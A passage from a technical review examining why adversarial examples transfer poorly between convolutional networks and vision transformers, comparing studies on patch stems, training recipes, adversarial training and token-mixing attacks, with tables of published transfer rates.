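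Training has a larger role in studies of other kinds of similarity. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found that the mistakes of two models on ordinary images overlap less as their training methods diverge. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared the internal representations of 64 vision models and found that the training objective, such as classification or self-supervision, was the main influence on how consistent similarities were across datasets. Neither study measured adversarial transfer, so they do not contradict the ranking, but they give a reason to doubt that leaving out training is harmless.

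Nobody appears to have repeated the regression on a different set of networks. The independent matrix from Maho and colleagues is consistent with its general finding, with some exceptions: EfficientNet-B0 was a better source than a medium MixNet for attacking a large MixNet, and attacks transferred strongly from ConViT to Twins, which Hwang and colleagues place in different clusters.

The closest later work on a similar scale is *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which paired 36 architectures with two kinds of training, standard and adversarial (training on perturbed images). It treats architecture, training and model size as separate factors and covers a selected part of the 72 × 72 possible pairs. Its main claim is that adversarially trained models are better sources, an effect that a feature list cannot capture if it omits the type of training. Hwang and colleagues could add the type of training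 to their features and test the regressor on held-out networks without running new attacks.

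## Testing whether patchification causes low transfer

In the regression by Hwang and colleagues, the stem ranked near the top, but a regression over public networks cannot separate the effect of the stem from the effects of other design features that come with it. Iijima and colleagues ran a more direct test with one network, ConvMixer. They suspected that patch embedding, another name for patchification, causes the low transfer between convolutional networks and ViTs. If so, ConvMixer, a convolutional network that begins with patch embedding, should also have low transfer to and from ordinary convolutional networks.

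### The ConvMixer experiment

Iijima and colleagues compared ConvMixer with ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and a ViT, at a budget of 8/255 and counting only images that both networks in a pair had right. Their test set, CIFAR-10, has 10,000 pictures of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, which they enlarged to 224×224 to suit the pre-trained ViT. They ran the four attacks in AutoAttack separately:

- APGD-ce is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It raises the ordinary training loss.
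- APGD-t takes similar steps but pushes the image towards a particular wrong class.
- FAB-t looks for the smallest change that crosses the source model's decision boundary.
- Square uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that work on the source model.

Each attack fooled its own source network on at least 99.6% of images, but their transfer rates differed widely. FAB-t fooled the other four networks on at most 1.4% of images, even from ResNet18 to ResNet50. This is expected, since a perturbation that barely crosses one network's decision boundary will seldom cross another's. APGD-ce transferred best, so its rates are the most useful for comparing the architectures.

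A companion study, *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models* (Tanaka, Echizen and Kiya, 2022), used the same set-up with ViT as a source. The two papers give rates for ResNet18 as a source that are identical to two decimals, so they almost certainly used the same trained networks. The table combines their APGD-ce results, with sources in rows.

| Source | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | VGG16 | ViT | ConvMixer |
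|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 100 | 97.1 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 17.2 |
| ConvMixer | 48.9 | 47.6 | 40.9 | 36.5 | 100 |
| ViT | 9.6 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 100 | not reported |

Iijima and colleagues also tested ConvMixers trained on images scrambled with a secret key, a proposed defence. Perturbations crafted on the plain ConvMixer fooled these models on 31% to 75% of images.

### Where the hypothesis holds and where it fails

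The ResNet18 row fits the hypothesis. Although ConvMixer is a convolutional network, ResNet18's perturbations fool it less often than they fool ViT, and about a third as often as they fool VGG16. The order of ConvMixer and ViT reverses under APGD-t, where the perturbations fool ConvMixer on 8.3% of images, ViT on 5.5% and VGG16 on 33.1%.

The ConvMixer results do not fit the patchification explanation. Iijima and colleagues write that ConvMixer's perturbations "could not mislead the other four models", but they fooled those models at rates of 36.5% to 48.9%. ConvMixer's perturbations fool ResNet18 nearly three times as often as ResNet18's fool ConvMixer. They also fool the three convolutional networks four to five and a half times as often as ViT's do. If a patch stem kept ViT's perturbations from transferring to convolutional networks, ConvMixer's should have transferred about as badly.

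A shared patch stem also does little to improve transfer to ViT. ConvMixer's perturbations fool ViT only four percentage points more often than those of ResNet18, which has an overlapping stem, and ViT is the hardest of ConvMixer's four targets to fool. Neither study reports the transfer rate from ViT to ConvMixer.

So patches explain, at most, why adversarial examples made on ResNet18 transfer poorly to ConvMixer. Even this is uncertain, because ConvMixer differs from ResNet18 in other ways, including its large depthwise filters and a feature grid that stays the same size throughout the network. The experiment has no ConvMixer with an overlapping stem as a control.

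There is also only one trained network per architecture, and the networks probably differ in pre-training. ViT classified 99.0% of the test images correctly under ResNet18's nearly harmless FAB-t perturbations, compared with 92.7% for ResNet50 and 91.6% for VGG16. This gap suggests that ViT had learned from far more data. Neither paper describes how the group trained the other networks.

The test is also harder to interpret because the images were enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels, which stretches each original pixel over a 7×7 block. If the ConvMixer used 7×7 patches, as Trockman and Kolter's larger model does, each patch would hold roughly one original pixel and almost no detail. Patchification might have a different effect on ordinary photographs.

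Benz and colleagues found that, on ImageNet-style images, ViT-B's perturbations fooled ResNet-50 more often than ResNet-50's fooled ViT-B. Here the CNN's perturbations transfer better, with ResNet18's fooling ViT on 32.2% of images and ViT's fooling ResNet18 on 9.6%.

### Changing the patch size

Comparing ViTs with 16-pixel and 32-pixel patches is a cleaner test because the operator stays the same. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, measured transfer between ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16, a deeper and wider network with 16-pixel patches. They used 1,000 images that both networks in a pair classified correctly, and a budget of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For each pair they ran FGSM, PGD and a momentum attack and reported the highest of the three transfer rates.

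Their set also includes BiT-50, a ResNet-50 variant pre-trained on a large dataset, and R50-ViT, a hybrid of a ResNet-50 and a ViT. On the diagonal, the source is a separately trained copy of the target.

| Source | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | R50-ViT | BiT-50 | ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 95.8 | 84.1 | 75.5 | 34.9 | 60.8 | 18.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 57.1 | 99.6 | 88.9 | 22.6 | 43.4 | 13.9 |
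| ViT-L/16 | 55.6 | 78.4 | 89.6 | 30.3 | 42.5 | 13.0 |
| R50-ViT | 39.6 | 58.1 | 51.5 | 98.3 | 61.0 | 26.7 |
| BiT-50 | 4.5 | 10.9 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 100 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-56 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 9.7 | 22.5 | 85.9 |

Patch size clearly matters when ViT-B/16 is the source. Its perturbations fool the larger ViT-L/16 on 88.9% of images but ViT-B/32 on only 57.1%. The mismatch matters much less in the other direction. ViT-B/32's perturbations fool ViT-B/16 on 84.1% of images, more often than ViT-L/16's do. Part of this asymmetry probably arises because ViT-B/32 is harder to fool. Perturbations from BiT-50 and ResNet-56 also fool it less often than they fool ViT-B/16. Mahmood and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where the rate was 71.3% from ViT-B/16 to ViT-B/32 and 88.5% in the other direction.

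Even so, the lowest transfer rate between ViTs with different patch sizes is 55.6%, about five times the highest rate from BiT-50 or ResNet-56 to any of the three ViTs. A mismatch in patch size therefore explains only a small part of the gap between the two families.

An ImageNet test by Mahmood and colleagues suggests how much the position of the patch grid might matter. They attacked two versions of ViT-L/16, one for 224-pixel images and one for 512-pixel images, with a budget of about 16/255. Both use 16-pixel patches, but each patch covers a fourteenth of the image's width at 224 pixels and a thirty-second at 512. Perturbations from the 224-pixel version fooled ViT-B/16 on 90.9% of images, while those from the 512-pixel version fooled it on only 28.0%, close to the 23.8% for perturbations from ResNet-50. Resizing also smooths the perturbation, so the misaligned grid may not account for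 the whole drop.

Adversarial examples can also transfer badly between networks with the same patch size. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Restructure Embedded Patches* (2022) reports how often perturbations made on ViT-B/16 with a momentum attack, at a budget of 16/255, fooled other networks. They fooled ViT-L/32 on 55.0% of images, although its patches are twice as wide. DeiT-tiny and Mixer-B/16 have the same 16-pixel patches as ViT-B/16, but the rate was 32.2% for DeiT-tiny and 15.4% for Mixer-B/16, barely above the 12.2% for ResNet50. The Mixer-B/16 rate is far below the one Benz and colleagues measured for the same pair of architectures, so the absolute figures deserve some caution, but the order of the targets is hard to explain if patch size is the main cause.

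### Replacing the patch stem with convolutions

The opposite test is to remove the patches from a ViT. R50-ViT comes close to this, because a ResNet processes the image before the transformer layers do. (Mahmood and colleagues describe the reverse order, but the ResNet comes first in the hybrid that Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced.) If patch embedding protects ViTs from perturbations crafted on convolutional networks, those perturbations should fool R50-ViT more often than they fool ViT-B/16.

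The hybrid R50-ViT was not easier to fool than ViT-B/16 with perturbations from BiT-50 or ResNet-56. On CIFAR-10, BiT-50's perturbations fooled R50-ViT on 4.7% of images and ViT-B/16 on 10.9%, while ResNet-56's fooled the two about equally often. On CIFAR-100, BiT-50's perturbations fooled R50-ViT on 18.2% of images and ViT-B/16 on 25.0%.

As a source, however, R50-ViT was closer to the convolutional networks. Its perturbations fooled BiT-50 on 61.0% of images and ResNet-56 on 26.7%, compared with 43.4% and 13.9% for ViT-B/16. In Iijima and colleagues' tests, ConvMixer was also a hard target for ResNet18 but a good source against convolutional networks. ConvMixer has patches and R50-ViT has a ResNet in front, so being a hard target in these tests does not seem to require a patch stem.

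Comparing R50-ViT with ViT doesn't isolate the effect of the stem, because the ResNet also adds many convolutional layers. Hybrids can also behave differently from one another. In the ablation by Zou and colleagues, attacks from convolutional sources transferred much better to Visformer and LeViT than to ViT-B.

Shao and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 with the ResNet hybrid on ImageNet but reported numbers only for direct attacks. Under AutoAttack at the tiny budget of 0.001, accuracy fell to 39.8% for ViT-B/16 and 27.7% for the hybrid, even though the hybrid was more accurate on clean images (84.0% against 75.7%). The convolutional front end made the network easier to fool directly but, in the CIFAR tests, harder to fool with perturbations from BiT-50, so direct robustness is a poor proxy for transfer.

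### Studies that swap the stem but measure only direct attacks

The cleanest changes to the stem come from research on adversarial training. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, turned a ResNet-50 into a ConvNeXt step by step, and one variant differs from the ordinary ResNet-50 only in its patch stem. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, replaced the patch stems of ViT, ConvNeXt and an isotropic ConvNeXt with a few convolutions that shrink the image gradually. They also gave a patch stem to InternImage, a convolutional network that normally has a convolutional stem.

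The table gives accuracy under direct attack before and after the change of stem. All the networks were adversarially trained with a per-pixel limit of 4/255. The last column is for a type of attack not used in training, which instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to 2. The ResNet-50 figures come from Croce and Hein, and the others from Singh and colleagues.

| Network | Change of stem | Per-pixel limit | Euclidean limit |
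|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | overlapping to patches | 28.1 → 27.4 | 16.7 → 35.4 |
| ViT-S | patches to convolutions | 44.0 → 48.1 | 37.5 → 50.4 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | patches to convolutions | 44.2 → 45.9 | 36.6 → 49.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | patches to convolutions | 48.6 → 49.5 | 38.0 → 48.4 |
| InternImage-T | convolutions to patches | 47.0 → 47.0 | 48.5 → 47.2 |

Under the per-pixel limit, which transfer studies also use, the stem makes little difference except in ViT-S. Under the Euclidean limit, the results look contradictory because patches help ResNet-50, but removing them helps ViT and both ConvNeXts.

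An ablation by Singh and colleagues suggests why. They gave ConvNeXt-T different stems and measured accuracy under the Euclidean limit. The patch stem scored 38.1%, a stem that begins with a 7×7 filter, like ResNet-50's, scored 38.8%, and a stem of two 3×3 convolutions scored 47.8%. Widening the patch stem's filters to 7×7 while keeping the 4-pixel spacing, so that neighbouring patches overlapped, gave 38.4%. Overlap alone therefore made almost no difference, and filter size and how quickly the stem shrinks the image mattered more.

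*Robust Principles* (2023) also found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was more robust with a convolutional stem than with a patch stem, and attributed this to both the convolutional stem's overlap and its more gradual downsampling. Iijima and colleagues' hypothesis may therefore be too coarse in dividing stems into patchified and overlapping ones.

None of these three studies measured transfer, and adversarial training may itself change transfer. But Croce and Hein trained each of their variants normally before adversarial training, which gave them an ordinary ResNet-50 and one with a patch stem, with clean accuracies of 70.9% and 72.0%. Testing transfer on such a pair, with several training runs of each, would isolate the effect of the stem. If patchification causes the low transfer, a ViT's perturbations should fool the patchified ResNet more often than the ordinary one, and perturbations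 from another convolutional network should fool it less often.

Singh and colleagues made each ViT with a convolutional stem by copying all the other layers from a ViT with a patch stem, then training the whole network for another 100 epochs or fewer. Perturbations would probably transfer easily between the two ViTs because of their shared weights, so a fair test would compare how well perturbations transfer between each ViT and a separate convolutional network, in both directions.

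## Testing the effect of the training recipe

The stem experiments changed part of the architecture and tried to keep training the same. The reverse experiment trains one architecture in several ways and measures transfer between the resulting models. If that transfer stays high, the low transfer rates between families must come mostly from their architectures.

### Transfer between copies of one architecture

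Hwang and colleagues ran this experiment with ResNet-50 and ViT-S, alongside their comparison of 69 classifiers. They assembled three groups of copies for each architecture:

- Different random seeds: 21 ResNet-50s and 16 ViT-S models, which started from different random weights.
- Different optimizer settings: 28 ResNet-50s, with learning rates and weight decays from a tenth to five times the usual values and one of two schedules, and nine ViT-S models. For ViT-S they used only the usual values and smaller ones, because larger ones made training unstable.
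- Different training regimes: 22 ResNet-50s and seven ViT-S models.

The ResNet-50 regimes include PyTorch's standard training, four versions from the GluonCV library, and ten from a project that optimized ResNet recipes. Five more each use one augmentation (Cutout, Mixup, CutMix, or a version of Mixup or CutMix that mixes features). Another two use about a billion extra images, with semi-supervised and semi-weakly supervised methods. The ViT-S regimes are the original ViT recipe, DeiT's heavier augmentation, a later improvement of it, DeiT's distillation, and three self-supervised methods (MoCo v3, MAE and BYOL), which learn from images without labels.

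The table gives the average SAT score for each group and the transfer rate it corresponds to.

| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Optimizer settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training regime | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |
| Architecture (mean of all 69 networks) | 2.73 (15%) | 2.73 (15%) |

The attack's perturbations transfer between two ResNet-50s that differ only in their seed 69% of the time, so this is the practical ceiling for the attack. Changing the optimizer settings lowers the rate moderately for ResNet-50 and not at all for ViT-S, where the settings varied less. Changing the training regime cuts the rate by more than half for both architectures.

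Hwang and colleagues concluded that training matters less than architecture because 2.73 is lower than 3.27 and 3.44. They recommended that anyone who wants networks that behave differently design a new architecture rather than retrain an old one. But in the ResNet-50 column, the rate falls by 42 points when the training regime changes and the architecture stays the same, and by only another 11 points when the comparison moves to the 69 networks.

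### The missing comparison

The 69 networks also differ in their recipes. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their average includes the effects of seeds, optimizer settings and parts of the training regime, and they consider this unavoidable because each architecture needs a suitable recipe to reach high accuracy. The mean of 2.73 therefore measures architecture and recipe together. The ResNet-50 figures fill three cells of a table with four:

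| | Same recipe | Different recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 69% | 26% |
| Different architectures | not measured | 15% |

The empty cell would isolate the effect of architecture. Two extreme assumptions give a rough range for its value. If the 69 networks all had effectively the same recipe, the missing rate would be 15%, and architecture would account for the whole drop from 69%. If their recipes varied as much as the 22 ResNet-50 regimes, and the effects of recipe and architecture added up on the logarithmic scale, architecture would lower the score by only 3.27 − 2.73 = 0.54, from 4.23 to 3.69, which corresponds to a rate of about 40%.

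The truth probably lies between the two, since Hwang and colleagues excluded networks with extra data or distillation from the 69 but included both among the regimes. A range of 15% to 40% shows that architecture has some effect. But the range also includes 26%, the rate when only the recipe changes, so we can't tell from these data which matters more.

The 22 ResNet-50s may not share one architecture either. The GluonCV versions are labeled v1b, v1c, v1d and v1s. According to the feature list for the 69 networks, the v1c version of ResNet-101 has a stem of three 3×3 convolutions, while the ordinary ResNet-101 has a single 7×7 convolution. If the ResNet-50s follow the same naming, some of the difference between training regimes is due to the stems, which would make training look more important than it is. The ten optimized ResNets could have the opposite effect on the average, because they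 contribute 45 of the 231 pairs and their recipes plausibly resemble one another.

### ResNets trained on hashtagged photographs

Benz and colleagues tested a strong change in training, though they did not highlight it. Their transfer table includes ResNets pre-trained on hashtagged photographs with semi-weak supervision. Perturbations from the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-18 on 80.6% of images, while those from the semi-weakly supervised ResNet-50 fooled it on 49.4%.

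Perturbations from ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 each fooled ResNet-18 on about 41% of images. Changing how the source ResNet-50 was trained lowered the fooling rate on ResNet-18 by 31 points, nearly four fifths of the 40-point drop from replacing the ordinary ResNet-50 with a ViT.

This large effect comes from one pair of checkpoints and combines a new training method with far more data, so it does not show what an ordinary change of augmentation would do. It still undermines the common reading of a high transfer rate between two ResNets as evidence that convolutional networks share weaknesses, because the ordinary ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 probably also shared a training recipe.

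### Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, changed one part of the training recipe at a time. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who tested attacks on MLP models.) They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from scratch and fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They used three random seeds for each setting, attacked the networks with PGD, and tested the perturbations on four other convolutional networks. An attack counted as a success only if both the attacked network and the test network classified the image correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

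Each ingredient was tested at five strengths. Mixup and CutMix were applied to between 10% and 90% of the training images. Cutout hid increasingly large squares of the image. Label smoothing moved between 0.1 and 0.5 of the label's probability from the true class to the others. The table gives transfer rates at a budget of 8/255, averaged over the four targets. It also includes sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that keeps the loss low under small changes to the network's weights.

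| Training of the source model | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81 | 27 |
| Mixup, weakest | 60 | 17 |
| Mixup, strongest | 34 | 10 |
| CutMix, weakest | 48 | 14 |
| CutMix, strongest | 19 | 8 |
| Label smoothing, weakest | 50 | 11 |
| Label smoothing, strongest | 53 | 9 |
| Cutout, weakest | 80 | 26 |
| Cutout, strongest | 65 | 23 |
| SAM | 97 | 52 |

Strong CutMix lowers the rate by three quarters on CIFAR-10, and even the weakest label smoothing lowers it by more than a third. Cutout, which does not change the labels, lowers the rate only slightly unless it hides large areas. The source architecture is the same within each column, so its token-mixing operator and stem cannot explain any of these differences.

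Zhang and colleagues explain the results by two properties of the source model. One is gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients of source $F$ and target $G$ at the same image:

$$S(F, G) = \frac{\nabla_x L_F \cdot \nabla_x L_G}{\lVert \nabla_x L_F\rVert_2\, \lVert \nabla_x L_G\rVert_2}$$

A value of 1 means that the same small change raises both losses fastest, and 0 means that the two directions are unrelated. The other property is smoothness, or how slowly the source's gradient changes as the image changes. They measure it by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and a smaller value means a smoother model. A gradient that changes little near the image still points in a useful direction after several attack steps.

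They also derive a lower bound on the probability of transfer. Once the attack reliably fools the source and the two networks are accurate, the bound has roughly the form

$$C - k\sqrt{1 - S}$$

with positive $C$ and $k$, where $S$ is the lowest gradient similarity over the data. Higher similarity raises the bound, and so does a smoother source, through the constants. A lower bound does not predict the actual rate, so the evidence that the two properties matter comes mainly from measurements. Across all the training methods, smoothness and gradient similarity together explained 69% to 92% of the variance in transfer rates, depending on target and budget. The source's clean accuracy alone had almost no consistent relationship with transfer.

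Augmentation lowers the gradient similarity between source and target. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the source learning from a different distribution of images and labels than the target. Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing, which all change the labels, lower similarity the most. The average similarity between a plain ResNet-18 and a plain VGG-16 was 0.141, compared with 0.035 when the ResNet-18 was trained with Mixup. Label smoothing also makes the source smoother, which should help transfer, but not enough to offset the loss of similarity.

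### Sharing a recipe does not guarantee transfer

If training with similar recipes made two networks fail on the same perturbations, an attacker should train the source the same way as the target. Zhang and colleagues tested this with VGG-16 targets trained on CIFAR-10 in six ways. For each target, they compared a plain ResNet-18 source with one trained the same way as the target. The table gives transfer rates in percent.

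| Training of the VGG-16 target | Plain source | Source trained like the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 69.3 | 54.4 |
| CutMix | 79.5 | 54.6 |
| Label smoothing | 72.3 | 46.7 |
| Cutout | 76.3 | 79.1 |
| Adversarial training, budget 0.01 | 51.3 | 77.0 |
| Adversarial training, budget 0.05 | 22.5 | 69.6 |

The plain source did 15 to 26 points better against targets trained with Mixup, CutMix or label smoothing. A matching recipe helped a lot only when the target was adversarially trained. The augmentations therefore mainly affect the quality of the source model, and a measure of mutual similarity such as SAT would mix that effect with any real similarity between the networks.

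The Mixup row is also hard to explain with the theory. The plain source transferred better to the Mixup target than the Mixup source did, although its gradient similarity to the target was only 0.038, compared with 0.160 for the Mixup source. Smoothness may explain this, since Mixup mostly made the CIFAR-10 models less smooth. If so, smoothness outweighed a fourfold difference in gradient similarity, and comparing gradients at the clean image would have led to choosing the wrong source.

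These results also make it harder to attribute the asymmetry between families to the training recipe. Vision transformers are usually trained with heavy augmentation, so they should be poor sources, while older ResNets should be good ones. But Benz and colleagues found that perturbations from ViT-B transferred better than those from ResNet-50. Some other difference between the two networks, or the ViT's extra pre-training data, must more than offset the effect of the recipe.

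ConvNeXt's recipe includes Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing, but in the benchmark by Li and colleagues ConvNeXt-B was about as good a source of transferable adversarial examples as ResNet-50. ConvNeXt's design may make up for any transfer lost to its recipe, or the public ResNet-50 in that benchmark may have had a modern recipe too. The same augmentations may also reduce transfer less in the much longer training of ImageNet models than on the small datasets that Zhang and colleagues used.

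### Changing the recipe of a vision transformer

In the closest test on ordinary ImageNet models, Zhang and colleagues compared public ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 models with versions trained with SAM. The public models had large-scale pre-training followed by fine-tuning with Mixup and other augmentation, while the SAM versions were trained from scratch. The targets were six convolutional networks, some adversarially trained, and the perturbation budget was 16/255.

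PGD examples made on the ordinary ViT-B/16 fooled the six targets 39% of the time on average, compared with 61% for those made on the SAM version. For ViT-B/32, the averages were 39% and 55%. Against DenseNet-121, the success rate was 37.6% with the ordinary ViT-B/16 and 69.9% with the SAM version. Examples from the SAM versions transferred better to every target, although these models were less accurate on clean images (80.2% against 84.5% for ViT-B/16).

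Both versions of ViT-B/16 have the same attention layers and 16-pixel patches, so much of the poor transfer from ViTs to convolutional networks depends on how the ViT was trained, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. The comparison changes SAM, pre-training and augmentation together, so we cannot tell which one matters. Attack strength matters about as much as training here. Adding momentum and random resizing to the attack raised the ordinary ViT-B/16 to 67%, above the SAM version with plain PGD.

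### Slight adversarial training

Adversarial training is a defence, but it also produces better source models when the training budget is small, and worse ones when it is large. Zhang and colleagues attacked commercial image-recognition services with perturbations from their ImageNette models. On Baidu's service, at an attack budget of 8/255, perturbations from the normally trained source succeeded on 30.0% of images. The success rate rose to 38.2% for a source adversarially trained with a small budget and fell to 22.2% for one trained with a budget five times as large. They explain that smoothness improves quickly at small training budgets and then levels off, while gradient similarity keeps falling.

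*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) showed how much adversarial training can narrow the gap between families. The sources were ResNet-50s adversarially trained on ImageNet at different strengths $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the maximum Euclidean length of the training perturbations. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a perturbation spread evenly over all 150,528 pixel values would change each one by less than a tenth of a brightness level, so networks trained at this strength are barely robust.

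The targeted attacks ran for 300 steps with a budget of 16/255 on 1,000 images, one from each class. They combined momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing, and raised the score of the chosen class. The table gives the percentage of images that each target model assigned to that class.

| Target | Ordinary source | Source with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Source with $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
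| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

CLIP, here also a ViT-B/32, was trained to match images with captions rather than to predict ImageNet classes. With the ordinary ResNet-50 as the source, VGG-16 was ten times as easy to fool as ViT. With the source trained at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it was a little over twice as easy to fool, and at $\varepsilon = 1$, less than twice. The source's convolutions and stem stayed the same, as did the targets, so the size of the gap between families depends on the source's training recipe as well as on the architectures.

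The best source still depends on the type of target. Success against the convolutional targets peaks near $\varepsilon = 0.1$, while the two transformers are easier to fool at $\varepsilon = 1$. Springer and colleagues suggest that a slightly robust network relies on features that many networks share, and that a very robust one does not use many of the fragile features that ordinary networks depend on.

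Their targets include two hybrids, LeViT and CCT (a small transformer with a convolutional stem). In a different test on these targets, they perturb one image until the source's final features resemble those of another image, then measure the cosine similarity of the two images' features in the target. As the source's $\varepsilon$ rose from 0 to 0.5, this similarity rose from 0.05 to 0.18 for LeViT, from 0.05 to 0.25 for CCT, from 0.07 to 0.21 for ViT and from 0.33 to 0.52 for VGG-16. On this measure the hybrids are much closer to ViT than to a convolutional network, whereas in the ablation by Zou and colleagues LeViT fell between the families.

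### Adversarially trained networks under one recipe

*Defense That Attacks* extended the comparison to many architectures. It trained 36 networks with the same protocol, free adversarial training, which saves time by using each gradient computation to update both the weights and the training perturbation. The standard versions came from TensorFlow's model collection. The transfer test used DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny as sources, and seven larger convolutional networks and ViT-B/16 as targets, each in both standard and adversarially trained versions.

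The attack, MIG, uses momentum but replaces the ordinary gradient with integrated gradients. For pixel $i$ of image $x$ it computes

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx x_i \cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s} \frac{\partial f\big(\tfrac{k}{s}\,x\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

where $f$ is the output of the network and $s = 20$. This averages the gradient over 20 versions of the image, from nearly black to full brightness, and weights it by the pixel's value. The budget was 16/255 and the test set had 2,000 ImageNet validation images. The results are target accuracies, so a lower figure means stronger transfer:

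| Source | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Adversarially trained sources had an advantage of six points against standard targets and 35 points against adversarially trained ones. This agrees with the tests by Zhang and colleagues, in which matching the source's training recipe to the target's helped when the target was adversarially trained.

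The paper also compares the two extreme settings, 13.2% and 32.9%, to measure how strongly adversarially trained models attack one another. This comparison is less reliable because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and the target accuracies include clean errors. Comparisons within a column avoid this problem. The experiment also used a single protocol, so it could not detect the decline at high training strengths that the two other studies found.

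The adversarially trained half of the experiment comes closest here to comparing convolutional networks and transformers under a matched training recipe. Transfer between convolutional networks left the targets with 9.0% accuracy, and transfer from ViT-Tiny to ViT-B/16 left 12.0%. The overall average of 13.2% covers 32 pairs, 21 of the first kind and one of the second. If all these figures are plain averages, the other ten pairs, which cross from one family to the other, must average about 22%.

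A gap of 10 to 13 points between families remains when every network has the same training recipe. It is smaller than the gaps in most tables of ordinary networks, but adversarial training may itself bring the families closer together, as the results of Springer and colleagues suggest. The only transformer source is also a very small network. The gap could come from attention or from the 16-pixel patches, and the test includes no ConvNeXt, hybrid or MLP model that could separate these two explanations.

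### A matched test for hybrids and ConvNeXt

Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50, DeiT-S and Visformer-S under both a traditional and a modern recipe, and these six models would fill much of the gap. Attacking each model and testing the perturbations on the other five would show how far transfer falls when only the recipe changes and when only the architecture changes. The traditionally trained DeiT-S is much less accurate than the other five, so its transfer rates would need to be interpreted with care.

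The same test could include ConvNeXt, since Liu and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 with a recipe close to Swin's. An attacker would craft perturbations on Swin-T and try them on the original ResNet-50, the retrained ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T. If the recipe matters most, the retrained ResNet-50 should be fooled about as often as ConvNeXt-T. If it is fooled about as often as the original ResNet-50, the difference would lie in the stem, the normalization and the other parts that ConvNeXt took from transformers. The test would need several seeds of each network, since Hwang and colleagues found that a third of perturbations fail when only the seed changes.

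## Attacks that alter how the source model mixes tokens

An attacker who has a network's weights can change how the network moves information between positions while computing a perturbation, without changing the weights. The stem and training recipe stay the same, which comparisons of separately trained networks can't guarantee, so any change in transfer must come from the alteration. Several attacks work this way. Their designers wanted higher success rates, but the results can also serve as a test of the token-mixing operator.

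Higher transfer alone does not show that the token-mixing operator matters. Most of these attacks make new random changes to the source model at every step, so the perturbation has to work on many slightly different versions of it. This keeps the perturbation from overfitting to any one version, which could raise transfer whichever part of the network the attacker changed. If the operator is the cause, the gain should depend on the target model. For example, making a convolutional source mix positions more like a transformer should help most against transformers.

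### Masking the inputs of MLP-Mixer

Lyu and colleagues designed their attack for MLP-Mixer as the source and named it Maxwell's demon attack. Before each Mixer layer, the attack multiplies the layer's input table $I_i$ by a mask $M_i$ of the same size:

$$I_i \;\rightarrow\; I_i \odot M_i, \qquad M_i = \begin{cases} \text{random zeros and ones, each entry 1 with probability } p & \text{with probability } P \\ \text{all ones} & \text{with probability } 1 - P \end{cases}$$

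The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Lyu and colleagues tried a range of values and chose $P = 0.7$ and $p = 0.8$. In Mixer-B/16 the table has 196 × 768 = 150,528 entries, so masking a layer removes about 30,000 of them, or 20%. Since the attack leaves 30% of layers unmasked, it removes 14% of entries on average. The attack then computes the gradient through the masked network and takes an ordinary step, so it combines easily with momentum or random resizing.

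The test used a perturbation budget of 16/255, 50 steps and 1,000 ImageNet validation images. About 30 models all classified these images correctly before the attack, so the transfer rates don't include errors the models would have made anyway. The table gives transfer rates from Mixer-B/16 in percent. SwinMLP-B replaces Swin's attention with fully connected layers.

| Target | PGD | PGD with mask | Momentum | Momentum with mask |
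|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 5.4 | 27.7 | 21.3 | 41.6 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 6.7 | 30.7 | 23.6 | 43.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.6 | 14.6 | 9.6 | 22.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0, adversarially trained | 0.6 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 8.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 9.6 | 11.1 | 8.7 | 22.0 |
| DeiT-B | 7.6 | 13.8 | 12.3 | 38.7 |
| ResMLP-36 | 18.5 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 52.2 |
| SwinMLP-B | 4.5 | 12.5 | 9.1 | 20.7 |

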